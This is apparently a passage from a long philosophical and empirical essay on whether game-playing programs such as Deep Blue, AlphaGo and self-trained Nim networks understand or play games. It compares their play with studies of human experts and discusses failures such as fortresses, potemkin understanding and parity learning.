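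Thompson's table also makes it harder to credit the programmer. Thompson didn't think of the moves, and the masters who faced them couldn't work out what they were for. The table therefore doesn't copy anyone else's skill, and if it lacks something a player needs, the reason must be the one in Block's footnote, that the processing is too elementary.

That reason is less convincing when the question is whether a player knows how to play. Few people would deny that someone who has memorised Bouton's list knows how to win at Nim with three heaps of up to fifteen counters. Intelligence is supposed to be general, but people can know how to do one narrow thing, and if they can do it in all circumstances, it isn't clear what more knowing how would require.

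Block's argument has more force when applied to understanding. Two people might make the same move in every position of Nim even though only one of them can explain why it wins. But explaining is also something a person does, so the difference between them looks purely inner only if we consider nothing but their moves. Ryle considered more than the moves. He asked whether a player would protest at an illegal move, applaud a good one or describe a threat. Much of the disagreement between Ryle and Block about games therefore goes away once we include these other responses. It would return only if the table, which nobody has built, also held a suitable response to every question about the game.

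### Was Deep Blue playing chess?

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Two years later the philosopher John Searle, reviewing a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books, wrote that Kasparov had been playing chess and Deep Blue had not. He argued that Kasparov was consciously studying the position and making plans, while Deep Blue was manipulating symbols that its programmers used to represent pieces and moves. The same symbols could have represented dance steps without changing anything in how the computer worked. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, scored the position at the end of each line of play and chose the move that led to the best score. Searle thought the real contest was between Kasparov and the engineers.

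John Searle used a variation on his Chinese Room to argue that no computer understands chess just by running a chess program. A man who doesn't know how to play chess is alone in a locked room. People pass him symbols that, unknown to him, represent positions, and he looks up in a book which symbols to pass back. If the book is good enough, he wins, and the people outside decide that he understands chess. He doesn't, although he too is running a chess program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Alan Turing described a similar arrangement much earlier, in 1948. A person could carry out Turing's chess program on paper without knowing that it had anything to do with chess.

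Kurzweil answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the man in the Chinese Room is only the central processing unit, a small part of the system, just as Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons do. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) estimated that a person following the room's rules by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation. He thought the understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols in those notes. The same reply applies to chess.

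Searle responded that neither the man nor the whole system has any way to get from the symbols to what they mean. In 1980 he had already answered the objection by supposing that the man memorises the book and does all the work in his head. The man would then be the whole system and, Searle argued, would still understand nothing. The philosopher John Haugeland, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, thought this confused two levels, because the man would be carrying out the operations that make up another mind, and his own ignorance would not show what that mind understood.

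Whoever is right about Chinese, Searle's argument is weaker for chess. The man can't learn the Chinese word for hamburger from the symbols alone, because hamburgers are outside the room. But a knight is just whatever moves as knights move, and people have long played chess by post using only written symbols. Suppose the man's book has him work out the legal moves and check whether the game is over. By following it, he would learn which symbols can follow which and which arrangements end the game. Eventually he might be able to teach a visitor the game without knowing it is called chess. If the book only listed positions and replies, he would learn much less. So what the man could come to understand depends on the program he is running, whereas Searle meant his argument to apply to every program.

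*How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, by the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997), had already answered people who said that Deep Blue couldn't be intelligent because it searched blindly. McDermott argued that any real explanation of intelligence must rely on parts that are not intelligent themselves, since otherwise it explains nothing. If grandmasters owe most of their skill to comparing the position with 10,000 others they have studied, we call this insight because they aren't aware of the comparisons, but a computer that did the same would seem to be plodding through a list. Block could accept all this, because he objects to how simply his machine's parts work together, not to the stupidity of the parts.

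McDermott did think that Deep Blue had very little intelligence, because it was so narrow. It couldn't pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. Giving a program more abilities could resolve this objection, but not Searle's.

### Belief, boredom and commitment

Dennett began by asking how we predict what a chess computer will do. *The Intentional Stance*, an introduction to his ideas, describes three ways. We can take a physical stance and study the electronics, or a design stance and study the program. We can also take the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as a player who wants to win and has beliefs about the position, and asking what it would be rational for such a player to do. In *Dennett's Ark*, a review in the London Review of Books, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird says that we take this stance because it works. For Dennett, this success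 is enough to justify treating the computer as a believer, and we don't have to find something inside it that looks like a belief.

The trouble is that the stance also works for very simple things, such as a thermostat, which behaves as though it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes the stricter condition that no single mechanism explains the same behaviour. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many signs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those actions, so saying that the animal wants food is informative. A single mechanism explains everything the thermostat does. A program that follows Thompson's table is closer to the thermostat, since one instruction about which number to choose accounts for all its moves. Deep Blue also followed a single procedure, but nobody could have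 carried it out by hand during a game, so spectators had to think about threats and plans instead.

The stance is also less useful for predicting superhuman players than Dennett's view suggests. We can predict that such a program will win, but usually not how, because anyone who could predict all its moves could play as well as it does. Berliner and Day presumably expected a sensible defender to keep the rook near the king, but Thompson's program did something else. If predictive success justifies talk of beliefs, we need to say which predictions must succeed.

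In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* (2007), Dennett replied to people who say that computers don't really play chess by asking what really playing it would be. The one clear difference he found between the best human and computer play was that computers don't know when to accept a draw. They can't be bored or embarrassed, or worry about losing other players' respect. Dennett thought these things belong to life outside chess, and that because computers are indifferent to them, anyone who beats a computer has to beat it fairly. He also argued that Kasparov's brain, like Deep Blue, must carry out a huge search with good ways of ignoring unpromising moves. This makes them sound more alike than they were, and Dennett grants that Kasparov could dismiss at once large numbers of continuations that Deep Blue had to examine. But he is right that Kasparov couldn't tell how his brain chose a move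 just by paying attention to his own thoughts.

Haugeland thought that a player's attitude to the game was essential. Henry Jackman explains the account in Haugeland's book *Having Thought* in his paper *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*. A chess player needs everyday skills, such as recognising a bishop or seeing that the king is in check. The player must also be able to tell whether what happens on the board meets the standards that make it chess, and must be committed to those standards. If a rook turns up on a square it couldn't have reached, a committed player finds out what went wrong and corrects it, or gives up the game. Without this commitment, in Haugeland's view, nothing on the board would count as a rook. He had written in an earlier essay that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn".

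Most chess programs reject illegal moves, much as Ryle's boy protests at them. Haugeland could answer that the commitment belongs to the programmers, just as Block credits them with his machine's puns. Jackman objects that Haugeland makes the standards true by definition. If all cats turned out to be robots, Haugeland would have to say that cats had never existed, but it would be more natural to say that we had been wrong about them. Jackman allows that the account is more plausible for games like chess, where changing the rules does make a different game.

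The claim that a player must care about the result is harder to support. A parent who doesn't mind losing to a child is still playing, and a retired master who has come to hate chess still knows how to play it. Caring may help determine whether someone is taking part in a game, but it has little to do with whether they know how to play.

### Do strategies play games?

The game designer Frank Lantz argued in 2024 that no existing AI can play a game. One of Lantz's examples is a printed card that gives the best move for every situation in Blackjack. The card isn't playing Blackjack, although a person who follows it is. Lantz doesn't count the dealer as a player either. The rules tell the dealer when to take a card, and if the dealer does something else, the players can have it corrected. The casino does seem to be playing, since it chooses to offer the game, sets the stakes, notices the results,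 and can change its approach or stop. A small child who barely understands the rules is playing too. The card differs from these players because it can't recognise the game as a game. It can distinguish a six from a seven, but not Blackjack from gin rummy.

Lantz thinks a Go program is a very complicated version of the card. His main evidence is that amateurs can beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs, with a trick discovered by Tony Wang and colleagues, and that the program doesn't notice it keeps losing. KataGo's developers do notice the losses, care about them and decide to change the program, and Lantz says this is what playing a game looks like. A friend told him that AlphaGo fails to play Go only in the sense that an aeroplane fails to fly because it doesn't flap its wings. McDermott had also used this comparison for Deep Blue. Lantz answered that the difference has practical effects,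 because mediocre players can exploit it. He thinks future systems could overcome the problem.

A strategy doesn't play games, but a running program carries out a strategy, as the person with the Blackjack card does. Lantz still has to explain why the person is playing and the program isn't. Noticing repeated defeats can't be the explanation, because a strong chess player who couldn't form new memories might fall into the same trap every morning and would still be playing chess. AlphaZero's training does respond to defeats, at least in that the program's parameters change, but the training process doesn't choose to play Go or decide when to stop. That leaves caring and deciding, and here Lantz's own examples are less clear than his conclusion. For instance, he isn't sure whether someone whose friends have bullied them into being the fourth player at bridge is playing.

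His argument is more persuasive as a warning about what game-playing programs can't do than as an account of what playing is. A program that can't change its approach after a hundred identical defeats lacks an ability that most human players have, whether or not we call what it does playing.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding in terms of abilities that are easier to test for than caring or consciousness. According to *Understanding Why* (2016), someone who understands why something is so can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reason and give the reason for the conclusion, both in that case and in similar ones. In Nim, for example, a player facing heaps of 3, 5 and 6 will lose against best play because the nim-sum is zero. Someone could know this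 only because a friend told them. To understand it by Hills's standard, they would also have to be able to work out which other positions are lost for the same reason.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) adds the related requirement that a good explanation lets people say what would have happened if things had been different. Adding one counter to any of those three heaps turns the losing position into a winning one, and someone who understands the position can say so without playing the game out.

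Philosophers disagree about what these abilities amount to. Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding: Not Know-How* (2018), accepts that understanding involves them but argues that they are the ordinary abilities that come with knowing facts, and not a practical skill like riding a bicycle. For testing a player it makes little difference who is right, because on either view a player without the abilities doesn't understand. The tests might look like this:

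| Ability | Test | Result that would count against the player |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | The player teaches a beginner, who then plays positions that the lesson did not mention | The beginner does no better than one who saw only the winning moves |
| Answering "what if" | The player judges pairs of positions that differ in one small detail | The player can't tell which details change the result |
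| Handling new cases | The tester changes the board or a rule and allows a fixed amount of practice | The player needs as much practice as a complete beginner |

A program can pass some of these tests without language. AlphaZero's value network gives a number that can serve as the answer to a "what if" question, and a program can attempt the new cases if the tester can change its rules. Explaining is harder, and a program that fails only that test may understand the game without being able to explain it, as some human experts do. Ryle's boy, who knows how to play but can't recite the rules, would fail it too, which is a reason not to use explanation as a test of knowing how.

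None of the tests would satisfy Searle, who thinks that behaviour can never be enough. Block's machine is also a problem, because a large enough table could hold the answers to any fixed set of questions. The tester can avoid this by choosing questions at random from a set too large for the player to have stored. Bouton's list is short enough to memorise, but for three heaps of up to 1,048,575 counters it would have about 183 billion entries, too many to memorise but few enough to fit on a large disk. With ten heaps of that size, no disk could hold the list. A player who still finds the winning moves must be using something much shorter than the list, such as the nim-sum. That would show that the player has a general method, but not that they understand why it works. To test that, the tester could switch to More's version of the game, in which whoever takes the last counter loses.

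## How does superhuman play differ from the play of human experts?

We assume that someone who wins master tournaments can also explain a move, spot an illegal one and cope with a changed rule, so few people would test them on these things. Whether we can assume the same of a winning program depends partly on how closely its play resembles a master's. Psychologists began measuring how masters play long before programs could beat them, so there are figures to compare.

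### How masters choose a move

For a study published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players, including some of the best grandmasters in the world, an unfamiliar position and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) gives figures for the position that de Groot used most. Five grandmasters mentioned 35 positions on average before they chose, and five strong amateurs mentioned 31. The grandmasters' lines of play averaged 5.4 half-moves and the amateurs' 4.8. But on a scale from 0 for a losing move to 5 for a winning one, the grandmasters' choices scored 4.8 and the amateurs' 2.6. De Groot concluded that the grandmasters searched no more than the amateurs but looked at better moves.

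Gobet repeated the experiment with the same position and 48 Swiss players, 12 in each of four rating bands:

| | 2200–2450 (masters) | 2000–2200 | 1800–2000 | 1600–1800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the chosen move | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Positions mentioned | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Different first moves considered | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Average depth in half-moves | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
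| Minutes before starting to search | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

The masters considered the fewest first moves and followed them a little further. Average depth rose by about 0.6 half-moves for every 200 rating points. The longest line, 23 half-moves, came from a player in the 1800–2000 band. Gobet suggests that this player couldn't judge the intermediate positions, so he kept going until he reached an ending simple enough to assess.

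The position may have been too easy to make masters search hard. When Campitelli and Gobet used complex positions, stronger players searched much deeper and faster than weaker ones, and some counts were ten times those in earlier studies. In *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011), Connors, Burns and Campitelli tested 22 players, including six grandmasters. The players with international titles searched faster than the others, but the results supported de Groot's overall conclusion. Masters can search more than weaker players when they need to, but a good deal of their advantage lies in knowing where to look and when to stop.

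### Five seconds at the board

De Groot also found that masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested this with a master, a good club player and a beginner. The master was Hans Berliner, who four years later failed to beat Thompson's table in Toronto. Each player saw a board for five seconds and then set up the pieces from memory on another. With positions of 24 to 26 pieces from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four.

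Chase and Simon then put the same pieces on random squares. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. This suggests that masters don't have unusually good memories in general. Chase and Simon proposed that masters remember familiar groups of four or five pieces, called chunks, and can hold about as many chunks as anyone else can hold single items. The players' timing gave some support to this, since they placed pieces in quick bursts, with pauses of two seconds or more that seemed to mark the start of a new chunk.

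Stronger chess players have a small advantage in recalling random boards, although textbooks often say they have none. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's own. Players recall about one extra piece for every 400 rating points on random boards, compared with about five on real positions. This small advantage fits the theory of chunks, because someone who knows many thousands of patterns will occasionally find one on a random board by chance.

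A chess program would get full marks on both kinds of board because it stores the exact position, whether or not the position makes sense. Its score would therefore be no guide to how well it plays, whereas a person's score on real positions is a good one.

### Looking ahead in simpler games

Chess is so complicated that it is hard to build a model that predicts what a particular person will play. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a simpler game, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. Their model gives points for patterns on the board, searches the most promising sequences of moves, and sometimes overlooks a pattern, as people do. It predicted about 41 per cent of people's moves and, less accurately, how long they took and where they looked.

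Thirty people played the game in a laboratory over five sessions and improved by about 90 Elo points. If the model is roughly right, 36 of those points came from planning further ahead and 46 from overlooking less. The players did not get better at judging what the patterns were worth, although a thousand people who played on their phones did. A conventional chess engine does not need to learn to overlook less by paying better attention, because it applies its whole evaluation to every position it rates.

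People can also make sensible judgements about a game they have never played. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented 121 games by varying the rules of tic-tac-toe and its relatives, and asked 238 people to estimate from the rules alone who would win. For the 78 games whose true result the researchers could work out, that result accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in people's estimates. Across all 121 games, a model that simulates about six quick games, looking only one move ahead in each, accounted for 81 per cent of the variation. A model with deeper search accounted for only 65 per cent, even though it plays better.

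Another group judged how much fun the games would be. Their favourite uses a five-by-five board, and a player who gets three in a row loses. By contrast, an AlphaZero-style program can't usefully evaluate a new game until it has trained on it, because its network starts with random parameters.

### Billions of positions, or just one

Programs differ from people most obviously in how much they search:

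| Player | Positions a minute | Compared with the Swiss masters |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss masters, thinking aloud | 4.8 | 1 |
| AlphaZero | 4.8 million | 1 million times as many |
| Deep Blue | 12 billion | 2.5 billion times as many |
| Stockfish 18 on the fastest hardware | More than 30 billion | More than 6 billion times as many |

The last figure comes from Stockfish's developers. The first figure counts only the positions that players mentioned, and masters probably recognise some things too quickly to report them. But even if masters examined a hundred times as many positions as they mentioned, AlphaZero would still examine 10,000 times as many as they did.

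Epstein, in *Building a Worthy Opponent*, adds that human experts play faster as they learn more, while many programs slow down because they have more knowledge to apply. Strong Go players search even less than chess players, looking an average of four half-moves ahead and considering at most three moves at each step.

Search accounts for only part of a program's strength. A program's neural network can choose a move without looking ahead, which is the closest the program comes to a master's first glance. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) gives AlphaGo Zero's network an Elo rating of 3,055 when it plays this way, only slightly below the rating of the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. With search, the same network reached 5,185. According to the Elo formula, the network alone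 would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a large network to predict Stockfish's ratings of moves. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess without examining any future positions. (Blitz gives people only a few minutes for the whole game, and Lichess ratings are not the same as official ones.) When it plays, the network relies on recognition even more than a grandmaster does, but it could not have learned its judgement without search, because Stockfish searched to produce the ratings used to train it. Stockfish itself now depends heavily on a network as well as on speed. Its developers trained the network in Stockfish 19 on hundreds of billions of positions rated by a network from Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

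### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. On the 37th move of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's, a move called a shoulder hit. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalls in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*, that players learn from childhood to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. Some spectators thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. The move turned out to be excellent, and professionals now accept moves like it.

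AlphaGo's policy network had first trained on human games, so it also gave an estimate of what a person would play. According to *Wired* magazine, it put the chance of a person choosing move 37 at about one in 10,000. The exploration bonus in the search shows how a program can still arrive at such a move. AlphaGo's formula was much like AlphaZero's. Suppose the search has tried the popular moves in proportion to their probabilities. Each of them then has a bonus of about

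$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}$$

while a move that it has never tried has a bonus of

$$c \cdot P \cdot \sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}$$

These are equal when N_all is 1/P. If the moves have similar average ratings, the search first tries a move with a probability of one in 10,000 after about 10,000 simulations. If that trial turns out well, the move's average rating rises and the search tries it again.

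The low probability shows that the move was unexpected, but most moves that a professional would play once in 10,000 games are terrible. Spectators can see depth in a move that has none. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) describes a move by Deep Blue that divided the analysts, some of whom suspected a subtle plan. The programmers eventually found that a bug had stopped the computer from playing the move it had calculated to be best.

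Professionals still had trouble with AlphaGo's moves after months of study, which is the better evidence that it played differently from people. In Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans*, the professional Michael Redmond says that people learn Go through stories about what a move is for, and that he found it hard to attach stories to the games AlphaGo played against itself. Other professionals had started copying one of its openings but weren't yet winning consistently with it, perhaps because they didn't know how to follow it up. Redmond also suspected that people still played a few standard corner sequences better than AlphaGo, because they had analysed them for generations.

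### Winning by half a point

Some of AlphaGo's moves looked weak because its programmers trained it only to win, while people tend to treat a bigger lead as better. In Go, the player with more points wins, whatever the margin. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* explains that AlphaGo would choose a 90 per cent chance of winning by two stones over an 85 per cent chance of winning by fifty.

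Suppose Black is 12 points ahead late in a game and has two reasonable moves. An attack would gain another 8 points, but there is a 4 per cent chance that it fails and Black loses by 10. A defensive move gives up 3 points but leaves only a 1 per cent chance of that loss.

| Move | Chance of winning | Value from −1 to +1 | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 96% | 0.92 | 0.96 × 20 − 0.04 × 10 = 18.8 points |
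| Defend | 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 10 = 8.8 points |

A program built only to maximize its chance of winning defends where a player trying to maximize the average margin would attack. If it defends three times, its lead shrinks from 12 points to 3, and someone judging by the score might think it was playing badly.

A person has good reason to prefer the larger lead. People make mistakes later in the game and often can't tell a 96 per cent chance of winning from a 99 per cent one, so extra points give them a margin for error. A program that can estimate its chances accurately has less need for that margin.

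Programs can play badly when every move seems to win. Ruoss and colleagues found that their chess network sometimes failed to finish off a won game because it scored several moves almost equally high and switched between them without making progress. They had to add a rule to deal with this. People often resign in such positions, but other programs play on, which may be one reason why the network's rating against programs was only 2299. Thompson's program was similarly careless in drawn positions. Programs can be designed to avoid this carelessness. KataGo has a small incentive to win by more points, in addition to its incentive to win, and it gives fewer points away.

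### Poker without reading faces

Go and chess players can see the whole board, but poker players can't see each other's cards. If they always bet with good hands and never with bad ones, their opponents will soon learn to fold. A good strategy therefore has to be mixed, meaning it assigns a probability to each possible action instead of always choosing the same one.

Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and no more cards to come. Alice has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and Bob has something in between. Alice bets 200. Bob can fold, or he can pay 200 for the chance to win 300. If 60 per cent of Alice's bets are with the unbeatable hand and 40 per cent are bluffs, calling gains Bob nothing on average:

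$$0.4 \times 300 - 0.6 \times 200 = 0$$

Bob gains nothing by folding either, because Alice makes an average of 100 chips per bet whatever he does. If he always folds, she wins the 100-chip pot each time. If he always calls, she wins 300 with her good hands, which are 60% of her bets, and loses 200 with her bluffs, which are the other 40%. Her average is then 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 200, which is also 100, so she doesn't need to know whether Bob is timid, reckless or angry about the last hand.

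A human expert would want to know how often Bob folds. If he never folds, Alice should stop bluffing, and she would make an average of 180 chips from the same hands. But if Bob notices, he can start folding whenever she bets. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy gives up some of these extra winnings in return for a guarantee that a player who alternates seats won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

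In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, used an approximation of such a strategy to beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. Between sessions it computed better responses to some of their bets, but it did this to repair gaps in its own strategy, not to learn their personalities. Dharna and colleagues note that it often made overbets (bets larger than the pot), like Alice's. Top players did not use them that way at the time. Libratus's successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables, where an equilibrium strategy no longer comes with a guarantee because two opponents can hurt a third without meaning to.

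Human experts do more than compute probabilities. Epstein lists modeling the opponent among the abilities that good players have and programs generally lack. Libratus shows that a player can be superhuman at two-player poker without this ability, even though many people think the game is mainly about reading the opponent.

### A position that people judge at a glance

In 2017 an institute set up by the physicist Roger Penrose published a chess position in which Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, and White has only a king and four pawns. White can draw without difficulty, but programs of the time evaluated the position as an easy win for Black. Black's queen, rooks and king are stuck behind a wall of pawns and can't move. The bishops are free, but all three travel on dark squares, so they can never attack a king on a light square. White only has to keep moving the king on light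 squares and not take a rook, because that would open the wall.

Chess players call this a fortress. A person who notices the wall and the colour of the bishops can see that nothing will change, however long the game goes on. Looking further ahead gives little help to a program that searches move by move, because the fifty-move rule won't make the game a draw for another 100 half-moves, and until then every line ends with Black far ahead on material. A program that scores the position as lost for White either way also has little reason to turn down a free rook.

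Stockfish 18 adjusts its evaluations using patterns it finds during the search, and its developers say it judges fortresses significantly better than earlier versions did. People can misjudge fortresses too. A position that looks closed may still have one way in, and a long search is more likely to find it than a quick look.

### Can a program be trained to play like a person?

The chess program Maia shows that whether a machine plays like a human depends on what people train it to do. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine versions of Maia on games between amateurs on Lichess, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900. The networks are similar to AlphaZero's, but they learned to predict what a person would play, including the mistakes, and they don't search.

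Maia predicted about half of the players' moves, and each version did best with players near the level it had trained on. Stockfish chose the same move as the players only about 33 to 41 per cent of the time. Limiting a strong engine's search makes it weaker but doesn't make it play like a person, because it still avoids some human mistakes and makes others that people don't.

Even Maia isn't exactly as strong as the people it copies, because imitating a crowd can produce better play than most of its members manage. If 60 per cent of players at some level find the right move in a certain kind of position, and the rest make various mistakes, a program that always plays the most popular move will be right every time.

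Maia also resembles people only in the moves it chooses. It doesn't run out of attention or remember boards in chunks, as people do. Van Opheusden and colleagues tried to match how people choose their moves as well, so they compared their model with people's response times and eye movements. A program can play strongly, choose human-like moves or think in a human-like way without doing the other two.

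### Why the same wins are weaker evidence

This is a reason to treat a program's wins differently from a person's. Everyone who becomes a chess master starts with much the same brain, which can consider only a few positions a minute and hold only a few things in mind at once. The only way to play well under these limits is to learn what matters in a position, and people who have learned that can usually use it to do other things, such as name a threat, teach a beginner or recognise a fortress. When we infer these abilities from a master's results, we are also relying on what we know about other people.

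Winning is evidence of another ability only if winners have that ability more often than losers do. Strong human players are much better than weak ones at recognising a fortress. But in 2017 the strongest chess programs misjudged Penrose's position just as the weak ones did, so a program's rating was very weak evidence of whether it would judge that position correctly.

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov wrote that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger". Refusing a tempting short-term gain would have been good evidence of such a sense in a person, but Deep Blue could refuse it simply because accepting led to a position with a lower score many moves later.

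The same reasoning should make us careful about failures. A person who couldn't explain any of their moves, or who thought Black was winning Penrose's position, would probably be a weak player, but we can't conclude that about a program. We also can't infer much from a master's success about abilities far from chess. Gobet and Simon report that the few studies of chess players' general mental abilities found no advantage over other people. But if a game can be played well only by grasping certain ideas, even a very unusual player's wins are good evidence that it has grasped them. Judging how often this happens depends on what researchers find inside the networks.

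Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, apply a similar argument to exams. An exam can test a subject with a few questions because people misunderstand it in a limited number of ways. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone set if anyone who misunderstands the concept in a human way would get at least one wrong. In Nim, for example, a teacher might choose three or four positions that catch pupils who add the heaps in the ordinary way or always try to make two heaps equal. A pupil who gets them all right has probably learned the rule. A program might get them all right and still fail on other positions for a reason no pupil would have. The researchers call this a potemkin, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

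The researchers looked for potemkins by testing seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked them to recognise examples, produce their own and edit existing ones. Among the concepts that a model had defined correctly, the potemkin rate was 55 per cent for recognising examples and 40 per cent for each of the other tasks. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it said that the word didn't rhyme.

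The 55 per cent is a scaled error rate. The models got about 27 per cent of the recognition questions wrong, and the researchers doubled that figure so that 100 per cent would mean no better than chance, since guessing would get half of the questions wrong. A common objection is that people can also recite a definition and then misapply it. To show that the models differ from people, we would also need to know how often people who define the concepts correctly make the same mistakes. The models are also old by now, and most of them answered without working through the problem first, so current models may do much better. Even if they do, the questions might not cover the mistakes that current models make.

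## Can a program win every game and still misjudge most positions?

Zhou and Riis describe a Nim board on which the first player can win every game by memorising one move. The board has one heap of 2 counters and 100 heaps of 1. After the first player takes the whole heap of 2, each turn can only remove one of the 100 single counters. Neither player has a real choice from then on, and because 100 is even, the first player takes the last counter and wins.

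Suppose the same player starts from a board with some of the single counters removed but the heap of 2 intact. The player can take both counters from the heap, one counter from the heap, or a single counter from elsewhere, and only one of these moves wins. If the number of single counters is even, the player must take both from the heap. If it is odd, the player must take one from the heap, which leaves an even number of single counters. A player who always takes both is wrong in exactly half of the positions that still contain the heap of 2, yet never loses when going first from the full board.

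Zhou and Riis would call this player a champion but not an expert. They compare a champion to a fighter who is hopeless in the jungle but can always force the fight onto the open savanna.

### A program that taught itself Nim

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on three Nim boards to see what self-play produces. The smallest board has heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the second adds a heap of 11, and the third adds heaps of 11 and 13. Their network was an LSTM, which reads its input one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items.

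| | Five heaps | Six heaps | Seven heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Simulations per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Elo rating against earlier versions | Rises quickly | Rises slowly | Levels off after about 420 rounds |
| Value network's accuracy | About 90% | Just over 60% | About 50% |
| Accuracy of always answering "winning" | 90% | 92.5% | 93.6% |

The last row comes from counting the positions with a nim-sum of zero, and it makes the 90 per cent much less impressive. On five heaps, 3,456 of the 3,840 positions are wins for the player to move, so a network that always answered "won" would do equally well. On the larger boards it would do far better than the trained network, if the 10,000 positions tested on each were a plain random sample. The training data probably didn't reflect this imbalance, because the two sides alternate in a self-play game,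 so about half of the positions were labelled "won" and half "lost".

The policy network's choice of move is a better test, because a network that always gave the same answer would fail it. The network did much better than random choice on five heaps but hardly better on seven.

On the full five-heap board, the policy network assigned a probability of 97.9 per cent to the only winning move, taking the whole heap of 9. Once that heap is gone, at most 384 of the 3,840 positions can still occur. To win every game, a player who opens this way needs a winning reply in at most 336 of them and doesn't need to know how to play the other nine-tenths of the positions.

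The program went wrong with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, where the only winning move is to take seven counters from the 9. The policy network gave a probability of 97.4 per cent to taking eight. The value network correctly rated taking eight as almost certain to lose, but in more than 4 million simulations the search tried the winning move only about nine times. A player who opens by taking the heap of 9 never faces this position, but a player who moves second will face it if the opponent starts by taking two counters from the heap of 7.

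More search sometimes helped. In one six-heap position the policy network put four losing moves at the top of its list, and the search settled on the right move after about 65,000 simulations. On the full seven-heap board the policy network rated all 49 legal moves about equally and the value network rated the results as even, so the search had nothing to guide it. After 4 million simulations, two of the winning moves had received 1.15 and 0.65 per cent of its attention. (Zhou and Riis list a third, taking seven from the heap of 9, but that move loses. The winning move in that heap takes three.)

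In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), Riis concludes that "impressive performance alone is not proof that a system has learned the underlying principle". The five-heap program is a fairly good example, although beating its own earlier versions doesn't show that it would beat everyone. The seven-heap program isn't, because it couldn't find a winning first move and so wasn't a champion either.

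### Why parity is hard to learn from games

In Nim, the right move depends on whether certain numbers are odd or even, a property called parity. If someone covers one of 100 coins, seeing the other 99 doesn't help you tell whether the total number of heads is odd. In chess and Go, seeing part of the board usually does help. A player with an extra queen tends to be winning, whatever is happening elsewhere. Neural networks learn by small corrections, and a network that has learned the value of a queen already makes better predictions and can build on them. With parity, a network that takes account of 99 of the 100 coins predicts no better than one that ignores them all.

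Self-play adds wrong answers to this. The training process labels every position by who won the game, so a lost position counts as won if the opponent later made a mistake. Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, gives an idealised formula for the damage. If each of L moves has a chance ε of reversing the result, the final result agrees with the true value of the position with probability

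$$\frac{1 + (1 - 2\varepsilon)^L}{2}$$

With a 1 per cent chance of a mistake on each move and 50 moves, the label is right 68 per cent of the time. With a 10 per cent chance and 16 moves, about the length of a random game on seven heaps, it is right 51 per cent of the time. Real mistakes don't follow this pattern exactly, because a bad move in a lost position changes nothing. But Zhou and Riis found in an earlier paper, *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), that even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network to guessing the parity of moderately long strings.

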